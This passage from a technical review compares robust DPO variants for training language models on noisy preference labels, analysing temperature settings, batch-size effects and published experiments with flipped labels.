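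Temperatures from different papers are hard to compare because the spread of the losses depends on β. Early in training, the standard deviation of the loss is about β/2 times that of h, the difference between the two log-probability ratios. If h has a standard deviation of 1, the implied radius is about 0.5 for KLDPO's largest runs (β = 0.01, τ = 0.005) and about 0.001 for Dr. DPO (β = 0.1, τ = 1).

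Xu and colleagues prove their error bounds for a ball of constant radius, but their algorithm holds the temperature τ constant instead, so it trains a different objective from the one the bounds cover.

### Small batches weaken both methods

Dr. DPO and KLDPO compute their weights within each batch, so the effective ball is smaller than the temperature implies. The next table shows the average batch loss at τ = 0.1 for a large dataset in which half the pairs have a loss of 0.1 and half have a loss of 1.0.

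| Pairs per batch | Optimistic loss | Pessimistic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Whole dataset | 0.17 | 0.93 |

Both losses start at the plain DPO average and approach their full values as the batch grows. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of a batch average is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the full average, which makes the optimistic loss too high and the pessimistic loss too low. In this example, a batch of eight pairs is nearly enough, but it would have to be larger if high-loss pairs were rarer.

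Batch size also limits the radius, because the divergence in a batch of B pairs cannot exceed log B, which is 2.08 for 8 pairs and 4.85 for 128. Below that limit, a radius of η leaves an effective sample size of B × e^(−η) pairs, measured by the entropy of the weights. A batch of 128 is equivalent to 110 pairs at a radius of 0.154 and 17 at a radius of 2, so each step at the larger radius relies on very little data. Wu and colleagues likewise advise a larger sample when the radius is large.

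Using the same radius for every batch causes a different problem, because the number of wrong labels varies by chance. With 20% of labels wrong, a batch of 128 usually contains between 16 and 35 wrong ones, and dropping them requires a radius between about 0.13 and 0.32. This may be another reason why the best radii for ANTIDOTE were above the formula's value, since a ball sized for the average batch is too small for many batches.

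### Errors that more data does not remove

Some theoretical work recommends far smaller balls because it addresses a different kind of uncertainty. The gradient penalty in WDPO, for example, approximates the worst case in a Wasserstein ball whose radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A ball of that size covers sampling error, the difference between the n observed pairs and the population they were drawn from.

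The equivalent KL radius shrinks even faster, as 1/n, because KL divergence grows with the square of a small deviation. For a small radius η, the worst-case loss is about the average loss plus √(2η) standard deviations of the loss. A radius of 2/n therefore adds two standard errors of the average, a common statistical safety margin. With 60,000 pairs, that radius is about 0.00003, while dropping 20% of the labels requires a radius nearly 7,000 times as large.

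Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not reduce the share of wrong labels, so the radius for label error need not shrink as the dataset grows. Wang and colleagues likewise separate label error from sampling error, bounding the true loss by the sum of the training loss, a term for the mismatch between recorded and true preferences, and a term for sampling error. Only the last is sure to vanish as the dataset grows. For example, if every comparison has one correct answer, 20% of labels are wrong, and the loss is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the mismatch term is 0.2 regardless of the number of pairs.

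A shift in users doesn't shrink as n grows either. Xu and colleagues present WDPO as protection against such a shift, but the result that justifies its penalty applies to a ball that shrinks as n grows.

### What developers chose, and how

| Method | Setting | Values used |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | Temperature | 1 by default |
| KLDPO, 1-billion-parameter model | Temperature | 0.05 and 0.1 |
| KLDPO, 3 and 8 billion parameters | Temperature | 0.005, and also 0.01 for the larger model |
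| DPO-PRO | Chi-squared radius for each label | 0.008, 0.03 and 0.1 |
| TPO | Share of each label that may flip | 0.05, or 0.005 at 8 billion parameters |

The last two rows are the easiest to interpret. TPO's values are flip rates. DPO-PRO's values correspond to one standard error of an average over about 125, 33 and 10 votes. On a comparison with a 70–30 split, DPO-PRO's radii let the adversary shift the 70% share by 4, 8 and 14 percentage points.

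For Dr. DPO, Wu and colleagues compared temperatures by accuracy on held-out pairs from the HH dialogues. The best temperature fell as they flipped more of the training labels, which fits the idea that more noise calls for a larger ball. They recommend 1 as a compromise but concede that other applications may require a search. They flipped labels only in the training set, so the held-out pairs had none of the added errors but still had the original annotators' mistakes.

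Lowering the KLDPO temperature had no consistent effect on scores. Halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the 1-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score from 0.53 to 0.56. Halving it from 0.01 to 0.005 lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score from 0.75 to 0.72 but raised its mathematics score from 0.22 to 0.24. The paper's main text gives no rule for choosing the temperature.

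The search for ANTIDOTE's radius also seems to have used correct labels. Its best accuracy, 90.34%, is the same as the test accuracy in the main results, and the test images have their original labels.

Most real projects have only held-out pairs from the same annotators, and tuning on those can select the wrong ball size. Random flips don't change which model is most accurate, but flipping 40% of held-out labels shrinks a two-point difference in accuracy to 0.4 points. Held-out loss is a worse guide because flips can reverse the ranking. For example, if 90% of annotators share a preference and 20% of labels are flipped, plain DPO has a loss of 0.57 on the noisy labels and Dr. DPO at τ = 2 has a loss of 0.66, so the developer would keep plain DPO. On correct labels, Dr. DPO is better, with a loss of 0.33 against 0.41. If annotators favour longer responses, a model that shares their bias will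 score higher even on held-out accuracy.

A small, carefully checked set of pairs avoids these problems but gives imprecise estimates. With 500 pairs and an accuracy near 65%, the standard error is 2.1 points, about as large as many of the differences between settings.

Pessimistic methods need labels from the future users, which are harder to get. If a developer tuned KLDPO on held-out pairs from the original annotators, then with enough data the tuning would favor no reweighting. A developer with plenty of labels from the future users could simply train on them.

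### A temperature for each prompt

A single temperature treats every comparison as equally reliable. PC-Dr.DPO (prompt-conditional Dr. DPO), the method that Wang and colleagues used to train models on their own majority answers, sets one for each prompt. The model answers a problem 32 times, and the temperature is

τ = 2 × (share of the 32 answers that match the most common one).

If half the answers agree, τ is 1, and if a quarter agree, it is 0.5. The method builds eight pairs, each matching a response that gives the chosen answer with one that gives a different answer, then reweights the pairs against one another. In the full method, the model's likelihood scores can override the majority in choosing the answer. If all 32 responses agree, there is no losing response, so the prompt yields no pairs.

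A close vote might have gone the other way with another 32 answers. For a problem with two possible answers, Wang and colleagues bound the chance that the sampled majority differs from the model's usual answer. If the model gives its usual answer 70% of the time, the chance is at most 8%. If it does so 60% of the time, the chance is at most 53%. A low temperature on prompts with close votes tends to make the update smaller.

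In tests of five models on six benchmarks of mathematics and knowledge, PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the strongest of the other methods for training a model on its own answers in 24 of the 30 settings. Of those 24, 18 were outright wins, four were ties, and two were settings in which every method collapsed. PC-Dr.DPO lost in the remaining six.

The temperature rule accounts for only part of this. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, replacing the rule with a constant τ = 2 lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC, a difference of about three of its 83 competition problems, and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH500. The comparison doesn't show that temperatures should vary between prompts. A share can't exceed 1, so the rule never sets a temperature above 2, and a lower constant might have done as well as the rule.

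Two things also suggest the effect will be modest. Each round of training uses the previous round's model as its reference, so all margins begin at zero and the first gradient step is the same at any temperature. All eight pairs for a prompt also share the same chosen answer. If that answer is wrong, the group has no correctly labelled pair to shift weight to, and the method can at most learn the error more slowly.

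The main weakness, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that agreement measures how stable an answer is, not whether it is right. If the model gives the correct one of two answers only 30% of the time, a majority of 32 samples is wrong at least 92% of the time, and drawing more samples moves that figure towards 100%. In the collapse on competition problems described earlier, the rule therefore raised the temperature towards 2, its least cautious setting, as the model settled on wrong answers.

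## What direct comparisons show

Four research groups have deliberately flipped preference labels and compared language models trained on them. Only Wu and colleagues clearly tested optimistic reweighting against flip-rate corrections on the same labels. The other groups' experiments either omit one of these two kinds of method or leave unclear whether they included it.

### Dr. DPO's own test

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's HH dataset of about 170,000 dialogues. They swapped the winner and loser in a random 10–40% of the training pairs and ran every method for one pass at β = 0.1, with Dr. DPO at its default temperature of 1. Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the model has a positive margin. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the dataset's preferred response.

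| Method | Accuracy, 0% flipped | Accuracy, 20% | Accuracy, 40% | Win rate, 0% | Win rate, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.63 | 61.28 | 55.23 | 54.36 | 49.00 |
| Conservative DPO | 63.48 | 61.48 | 55.31 | 51.46 | 45.68 |
| rDPO | 64.37 | 62.53 | 57.11 | 52.15 | 53.54 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.22 | 64.19 | 58.83 | 56.67 | 61.65 |

Dr. DPO leads in every column. It also has the highest win rate with the larger Llama2-13B, at 63.67 compared with 60.54 for rDPO and 59.05 for DPO.

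Dr. DPO has most of its accuracy lead even without added label flips. It beats DPO by 2.6 points on the original labels and by 3.6 points with 40% of labels flipped, while its lead over rDPO goes from 1.9 points to 1.7. Wu and colleagues attribute the lead on the original labels to errors already in HH, which is plausible for such a noisy dataset.

Tuning may explain some of it too. On the original labels, raising DPO's β from 0.1 to 0.15 increased its win rate from 54.36 to 55.40. Penalizing drift from the reference model with a divergence other than KL, and retuning β, gave 58.45, which is higher than Dr. DPO's 56.67. The experiment's description also omits the flip rate that rDPO assumed, the setting rDPO depends on most.

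### A model that improves as its labels get worse

Dr. DPO's win rate is 5 points higher with 40% of labels flipped than with none, but its accuracy is 7 points lower. Random flips add no information about what people prefer, so something else must explain the higher win rate.

Chance is one possible explanation for the difference between the two win rates. Wu and colleagues give no error ranges, and if the rates came from independent samples, it would take about 800 test prompts for a 5-point gap to equal two standard errors.

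Another possible explanation is that the flips slow learning. At the start of training, flipping 40% of labels cuts the average push towards a unanimous preference to a fifth of its normal strength. A weaker push may help on HH, because *PLC-DPO* reports that every method tested on these dialogues eventually made the model worse, as the dataset's responses are poorer than those the model could already write. Dr. DPO learns quickly, so it may have trained past its best point on the original labels. But DPO lost 5 points when trained on the same flipped labels, so slower learning alone is not enough to explain the result.

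The two measures also test different things, since accuracy is how often the model ranks existing responses as the annotators did, while the win rate is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's own responses. Luo and colleagues found that the measures similarly diverged for RW-DPO, their per-pair method. As the flip rate rose from 0 to 30%, its win rate rose from 52.8 to 55.1 and its accuracy fell from 65.1 to 61.2.

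Dr. DPO's lead of 12.7 points over DPO with 40% of the labels flipped overstates its resistance to noise. For whatever reason, its win rate was 5 points higher with the flipped labels than with the original ones. Without that rise, the lead would be 7.7 points.

### Different winners at 30% and 60%

Kim and colleagues compared DPO-PRO, their label-only method, with DPO and Dr. DPO, but not with any flip-rate correction. They trained Phi-3-mini, a model of about 4 billion parameters, on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. A reward model, Eurus-7B, supplied the true preference probability q*, and they mixed it with its reverse to imitate flips at a rate α:

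q = (1 − α)q* + α(1 − q*).

The table gives win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, as judged by Eurus and by GPT-4o-mini.

| Method | Eurus, 0% | Eurus, 30% | Eurus, 60% | GPT-4o-mini, 0% | GPT-4o-mini, 30% | GPT-4o-mini, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.80 | 28.23 | 21.77 | 43.77 | 36.19 | 26.97 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.40 | 29.14 | 21.36 | 44.85 | 38.84 | 25.51 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.56 | 27.76 | 22.02 | 43.24 | 35.17 | 28.75 |
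| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.31 | 27.70 | 23.21 | 41.71 | 33.33 | 28.98 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.20 | 27.04 | 24.06 | 40.33 | 33.54 | 27.97 |

At 30% noise, Dr. DPO has both the highest Eurus win rate and the highest average reward in Kim and colleagues' figures, and DPO-PRO trails even plain DPO. This contradicts their claim that DPO-PRO beats the baselines at every noise level on the reward-model measures.

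The 60% column is a strange test of robustness because it reverses every preference. At α = 0.6 the formula becomes q = 0.6 − 0.2q*, so a 90–10 preference for one response becomes a 42–58 preference for the other. A method can't detect the reversal from the labels, so the best it can do is learn as little as possible from them.

At ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO treats any comparison with q between about 0.35 and 0.65 as a tie. At α = 0.6, every q lies between 0.4 and 0.6, so its best margin is zero on every pair, which would leave the model where it was before preference training. As the radius shrinks, fewer comparisons count as ties and the model learns more of the reversed preferences, and the Eurus win rate falls from 24.06 to 23.21 to 22.02. Dr. DPO follows the majority of labels, and here it finishes slightly below DPO on both win rates.

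### Whether a batch of two held Dr. DPO back

Kim and colleagues trained with two pairs at a time on each device and summed the gradients from four such groups before each update. With the usual implementation, Dr. DPO would therefore have reweighted pairs within groups of two.

Suppose 30% of labels are flipped, τ = 1, and the model has a margin of 2 towards the better response on every pair. In plain DPO, flipped pairs carry 30% of the weight. Dr. DPO would cut that to 5.5% with a full batch and to 14% with groups of two, so the small groups would keep about two-thirds of the reduction. They probably hurt Dr. DPO's performance somewhat, but it still came first at 30% flips.

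There is also some doubt about which loss ran. The appendix gives the Dr. DPO baseline as

τ log E[exp(ℓ/τ)],

which is the pessimistic objective behind KLDPO. The results fit the optimistic loss better. An optimistic method should beat DPO when 30% of labels are flipped and lose to it when 60% are, and this one did so on both win rates. Average reward points the other way at 60%, with 419 for this baseline against 400 for DPO. The formula is most likely a slip in the write-up, but the differences are too small to settle the matter.

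### The public health task

Kim and colleagues' second experiment used the maternal health programme, in which a language model writes scoring rules for deciding whom to call. They trained Llama 3 8B on 9,500 pairs built from 190 instructions. GPT-4o-mini labelled the pairs and also judged the results.

| Flip rate | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 |
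| 30% | 45.0 | 54.8 | 63.9 |

On clean labels, both robust methods trail DPO by wide margins of 15 and 20 points. When 30% of the labels are flipped, the ranking of the three methods reverses completely, with DPO last.

DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3% with clean labels to 63.9% with some labels flipped, the highest of any method. This rise is hard to attribute to robustness. At this flip rate and radius, DPO-PRO learns nothing from a comparison unless at least nine of the judge's ten answers agreed, and its best margin on a unanimous comparison is only 0.22, so it had less to learn from than the other methods. Either preference training was harming the model on this task or the test was too small to measure win rates reliably. Even a test on all 190 instructions would give each win rate a standard error of about 3.6 points, and a test on 20 would give 11.

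### Flip-rate corrections with the true rate

Luo and colleagues ran the fairest test of the flip-rate corrections, because they gave both corrections the true flip rate. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, with up to 30% of labels flipped at random and three random seeds per setting. They used the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 to compare responses to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on clean labels for two passes, so a score of 50 means as good as clean-label DPO. They did not include Dr. DPO.

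| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | Mean, 10–30% | Mean after one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 40.7 | 30.0 |
| Conservative DPO | not run | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 36.8 | 29.3 |
| rDPO | not run | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 45.3 | 30.4 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 54.0 | 39.2 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 54.1 | 39.3 |

After two passes, rDPO recovers about half of the performance that DPO loses to noise, while conservative DPO performs worse than DPO. This difference would be expected from the opposite signs of their extra terms.

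After one pass, however, the three losses are almost indistinguishable. The reason is probably the small β of 0.01, which keeps margins close to zero for a long time. At m = 0, a pair pulls on the model with strength

- ½ under DPO;
- ½(1 − 2ε) under conservative DPO;
- ½/(1 − 2ε) under rDPO.

These differ only by a constant factor. AdamW, the optimizer in this recipe, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels that factor. All three methods therefore train nearly the same model until the margins spread out, so they can't be distinguished in a short run at low β.

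### Gains that do not come from finding flips

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO change how they treat individual pairs, and their win rates hold steady as flips increase. Steady win rates alone do not show that the methods find the flipped labels. Luo and colleagues knew which labels they had flipped, so they checked whether the methods found them.

RW-DPO removed 3–5% of the total weight, and 26–51% of that came from flipped pairs, roughly twice what chance would give. It flagged only about 30% of the flips, and at least half of its flags were wrong. PLC-DPO placed about 11% of its weight on reversed labels. The share of that weight on flipped pairs equaled the flip rate, as it would if the pairs had been picked at random.

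That check used the final 1.5-billion-parameter model. *PLC-DPO* reports better separation with a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% random flips, where the average weight on the "flipped" option was 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for the rest. When the flips fell on hard pairs instead, separation was worse than chance at flip rates of 5% and 10%, and about equal to chance at 20%.

The results after one pass also suggest that some of the gain is unrelated to label errors. On clean labels, PLC-DPO led DPO by 10.7 points and RW-DPO led it by 11.0, but with 30% of labels flipped the leads were only 6.2 and 5.2. After the second pass, the leads on clean labels shrank to 3.8 and 2.8 points, while those at 30% flips grew to about 20, as they should with a correction for noise.

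Ranking the methods by accuracy on held-out pairs would have nearly reversed their ranking by win rate. Over the three flip rates, conservative DPO had the highest accuracy after two passes, at 66.2%, and PLC-DPO the lowest, at 62.4%. A developer who chose the most accurate method would have picked the one with the worst win rate.

### Dr. DPO on another benchmark

*PLC-DPO*, by a different group, tests Dr. DPO as one of its baselines. The table shows each method's win rate against DPO when both are used to train Qwen2.5-7B on the same flipped labels, averaged over three sets of prompts. Nectar and ORPO-mix are public preference datasets. ROPO combines a noise-aware loss with repeated filtering of suspicious pairs.

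| Data and flip rate | rDPO | Dr. DPO | ROPO | PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar, 0% | 48.3 | 46.2 | 25.9 | 50.0 |
| Nectar, 20% | 44.4 | 51.8 | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Nectar, 30% | 48.1 | 54.3 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| ORPO-mix, 0% | 50.0 | 50.8 | 50.3 | 50.9 |
| ORPO-mix, 20% | 40.2 | 50.6 | 62.0 | 60.5 |
| ORPO-mix, 30% | 41.5 | 51.9 | 68.7 | 69.5 |

Dr. DPO beats DPO in all four noisy settings, but by at most 4.3 points, far less than in the Dr. DPO paper's own test. ROPO does much better under heavy noise, but its performance drops sharply on the original Nectar labels, which illustrates that filtering can throw away good data.

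The rDPO column may not show results for a flip-rate correction, because the list of baselines attributes rDPO to a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues on a different problem, separating length from quality. If the column does show the flip-rate correction of Chowdhury and colleagues, its results conflict with those of Luo and colleagues, who found that rDPO beat DPO at every flip rate after two passes of training.

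The choice of β probably explains Dr. DPO's small effect. A correct pair with margin m gets e^(m/τ) times the weight of a flipped pair with margin −m, where m = βh and h is the gap between the log-probability ratios. If h = 20 and τ = 1, the correct pair gets 7.4 times the weight at β = 0.1, the value in the test by Wu and colleagues, but only 1.2 times the weight at β = 0.01, the value *PLC-DPO* used. At the smaller β, Dr. DPO is almost plain DPO, and restoring the ratio to 7.4 would take τ = 0.1. A model trained with a small β usually moves further from its reference, which makes up some of the difference, but a default temperature chosen at one β need not suit another.

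*PLC-DPO* also reports a smaller test, which used the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 80 prompts from the Vicuna set, with clean-label DPO as the opponent. With 30% of labels flipped, the win rates were 33.8% for Dr. DPO, 26.9% for rDPO and 61.9% for PLC-DPO. Each figure has a standard error of up to 5.6 points, and retraining adds more variation. DPO retrained on clean labels with three seeds, including the opponent's, averaged 41.3% instead of the expected 50%. Dr. DPO's 6.9-point lead over rDPO is within this variation, but PLC-DPO's lead of at least 28 points over both is not.

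### A disputed claim about extreme errors

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, study how far a single obviously wrong label can move a model, which average win rates do not show. They call a method robust if the influence of a flipped pair falls to zero as the model becomes certain that the label is wrong, a property known as redescending. By their analysis, DPO, conservative DPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO lack this property. Their method, Hölder-DPO, has it because it multiplies the pair's DPO gradient by σ(m)^γ, where γ is a positive constant.

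For Dr. DPO on a full batch, the claim is wrong. The normalizing factor is the same for every pair, so it drops out of the condition that the fitted model satisfies:

E[σ(m)^(1/τ) σ(−m) ∇m] = 0.

Adding a few flipped pairs shifts the model in proportion to their σ(m)^(1/τ) σ(−m) ∇m. This goes to zero as m goes to minus infinity, if ∇m stays bounded. Hölder-DPO uses the same factor, with γ = 1/τ. The general formula of Fujisawa and colleagues evaluates the loss on the flipped pairs alone. For Dr. DPO, this normalizes the weights over only those pairs, which removes the downweighting. The same happens in a batch containing a single pair. The claim is correct for the other three methods.

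Fujisawa and colleagues report that Hölder-DPO gave the most robust alignment in their tests, and that removing the pairs it flagged in HH also improved training with other methods. Hölder-DPO's ability to detect flips depends on the assumption that the true model gives flipped labels almost no probability. This assumption holds for preferences nearly everyone shares. If a share p of annotators prefers one response, the true model gives a flipped label an average probability of 2p(1 − p), which is 0.02 for a 99–1 preference but 0.48 for a 60–40 one.

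### Where the tests agree

The next table lists win-rate differences from DPO in percentage points. The opponents and judges vary, so the signs are easier to compare than the sizes.

| Model and data | Flips | Conservative DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, HH | 40% | −3.3 | +4.5 | +12.7 |
| Phi-3-mini, UltraFeedback (GPT-4o-mini as judge) | 30% | not run | not run | +2.7 |
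| Llama 3 8B, public health | 30% | not run | not run | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, UltraFeedback | 30% | −4.6 | +5.5 | not run |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Nectar | 30% | not run | −1.9 (identity unclear) | +4.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ORPO-mix | 30% | not run | −8.5 (identity unclear) | +1.9 |

Conservative DPO scored lower than plain DPO in both experiments that included it. Where the method labeled rDPO is clearly the flip-rate correction, it gained about 5 points over plain DPO. Dr. DPO gained in every case, by 2 to 13 points. The only evidence that Dr. DPO beats rDPO is one experiment by Dr. DPO's developers. Their tables appear to show one run per setting, and they don't state the flip rate they used for rDPO.

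All these comparisons flip labels uniformly at random, which suits both rDPO and Dr. DPO. None compares win rates for language models trained on labels that favour longer answers, although nearly every method failed in the earlier simulations when label errors depended on a feature of the responses. The models are also small, with at most 13 billion parameters.

Model judges add their own errors. With the 7-billion-parameter model trained on clean labels, PLC-DPO won 77% of comparisons against DPO on the 80 Vicuna prompts when Skywork-Reward-V2 was the judge, but 61% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same responses. Skywork also disagrees with 22.9% of UltraFeedback's original labels. If Skywork's judgments are treated as correct, a training set with 30% random flips has about 39% of its labels wrong, so even the "true" rate that Luo and colleagues gave rDPO may have been too low for the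 judge that scored it.

### Pessimistic methods and natural errors

None of these experiments includes KLDPO by name. The closest test of pessimism under injected errors is the ranking experiment described earlier, in which KLDPO did worse than pairwise DPO when every top rank was wrong. That result is consistent with the argument that pessimistic reweighting magnifies label errors, but the case is extreme. No one has measured how much KLDPO would lose on ordinary comparison pairs at a flip rate of 10% or 20%.

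There is even less evidence on natural errors. The 0% column for HH provides one comparison, since Fujisawa and colleagues cite reports that over 25% of HH's labels are inconsistent. Dr. DPO's accuracy there was 1.9 points higher than rDPO's. If a quarter of the test labels were wrong at random, this would correspond to a lead of 3.7 points on correct labels. *PLC-DPO* also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the original HH labels. Its own method won 56.5% against DPO, and the method it calls rDPO won 52.0%. The paper did not test Dr. DPO.

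For pessimism, the closest case is the total variation experiment by Mandal and colleagues, which used training pairs with an unknown error rate. They did not run an optimistic method or a flip-rate correction on that data.
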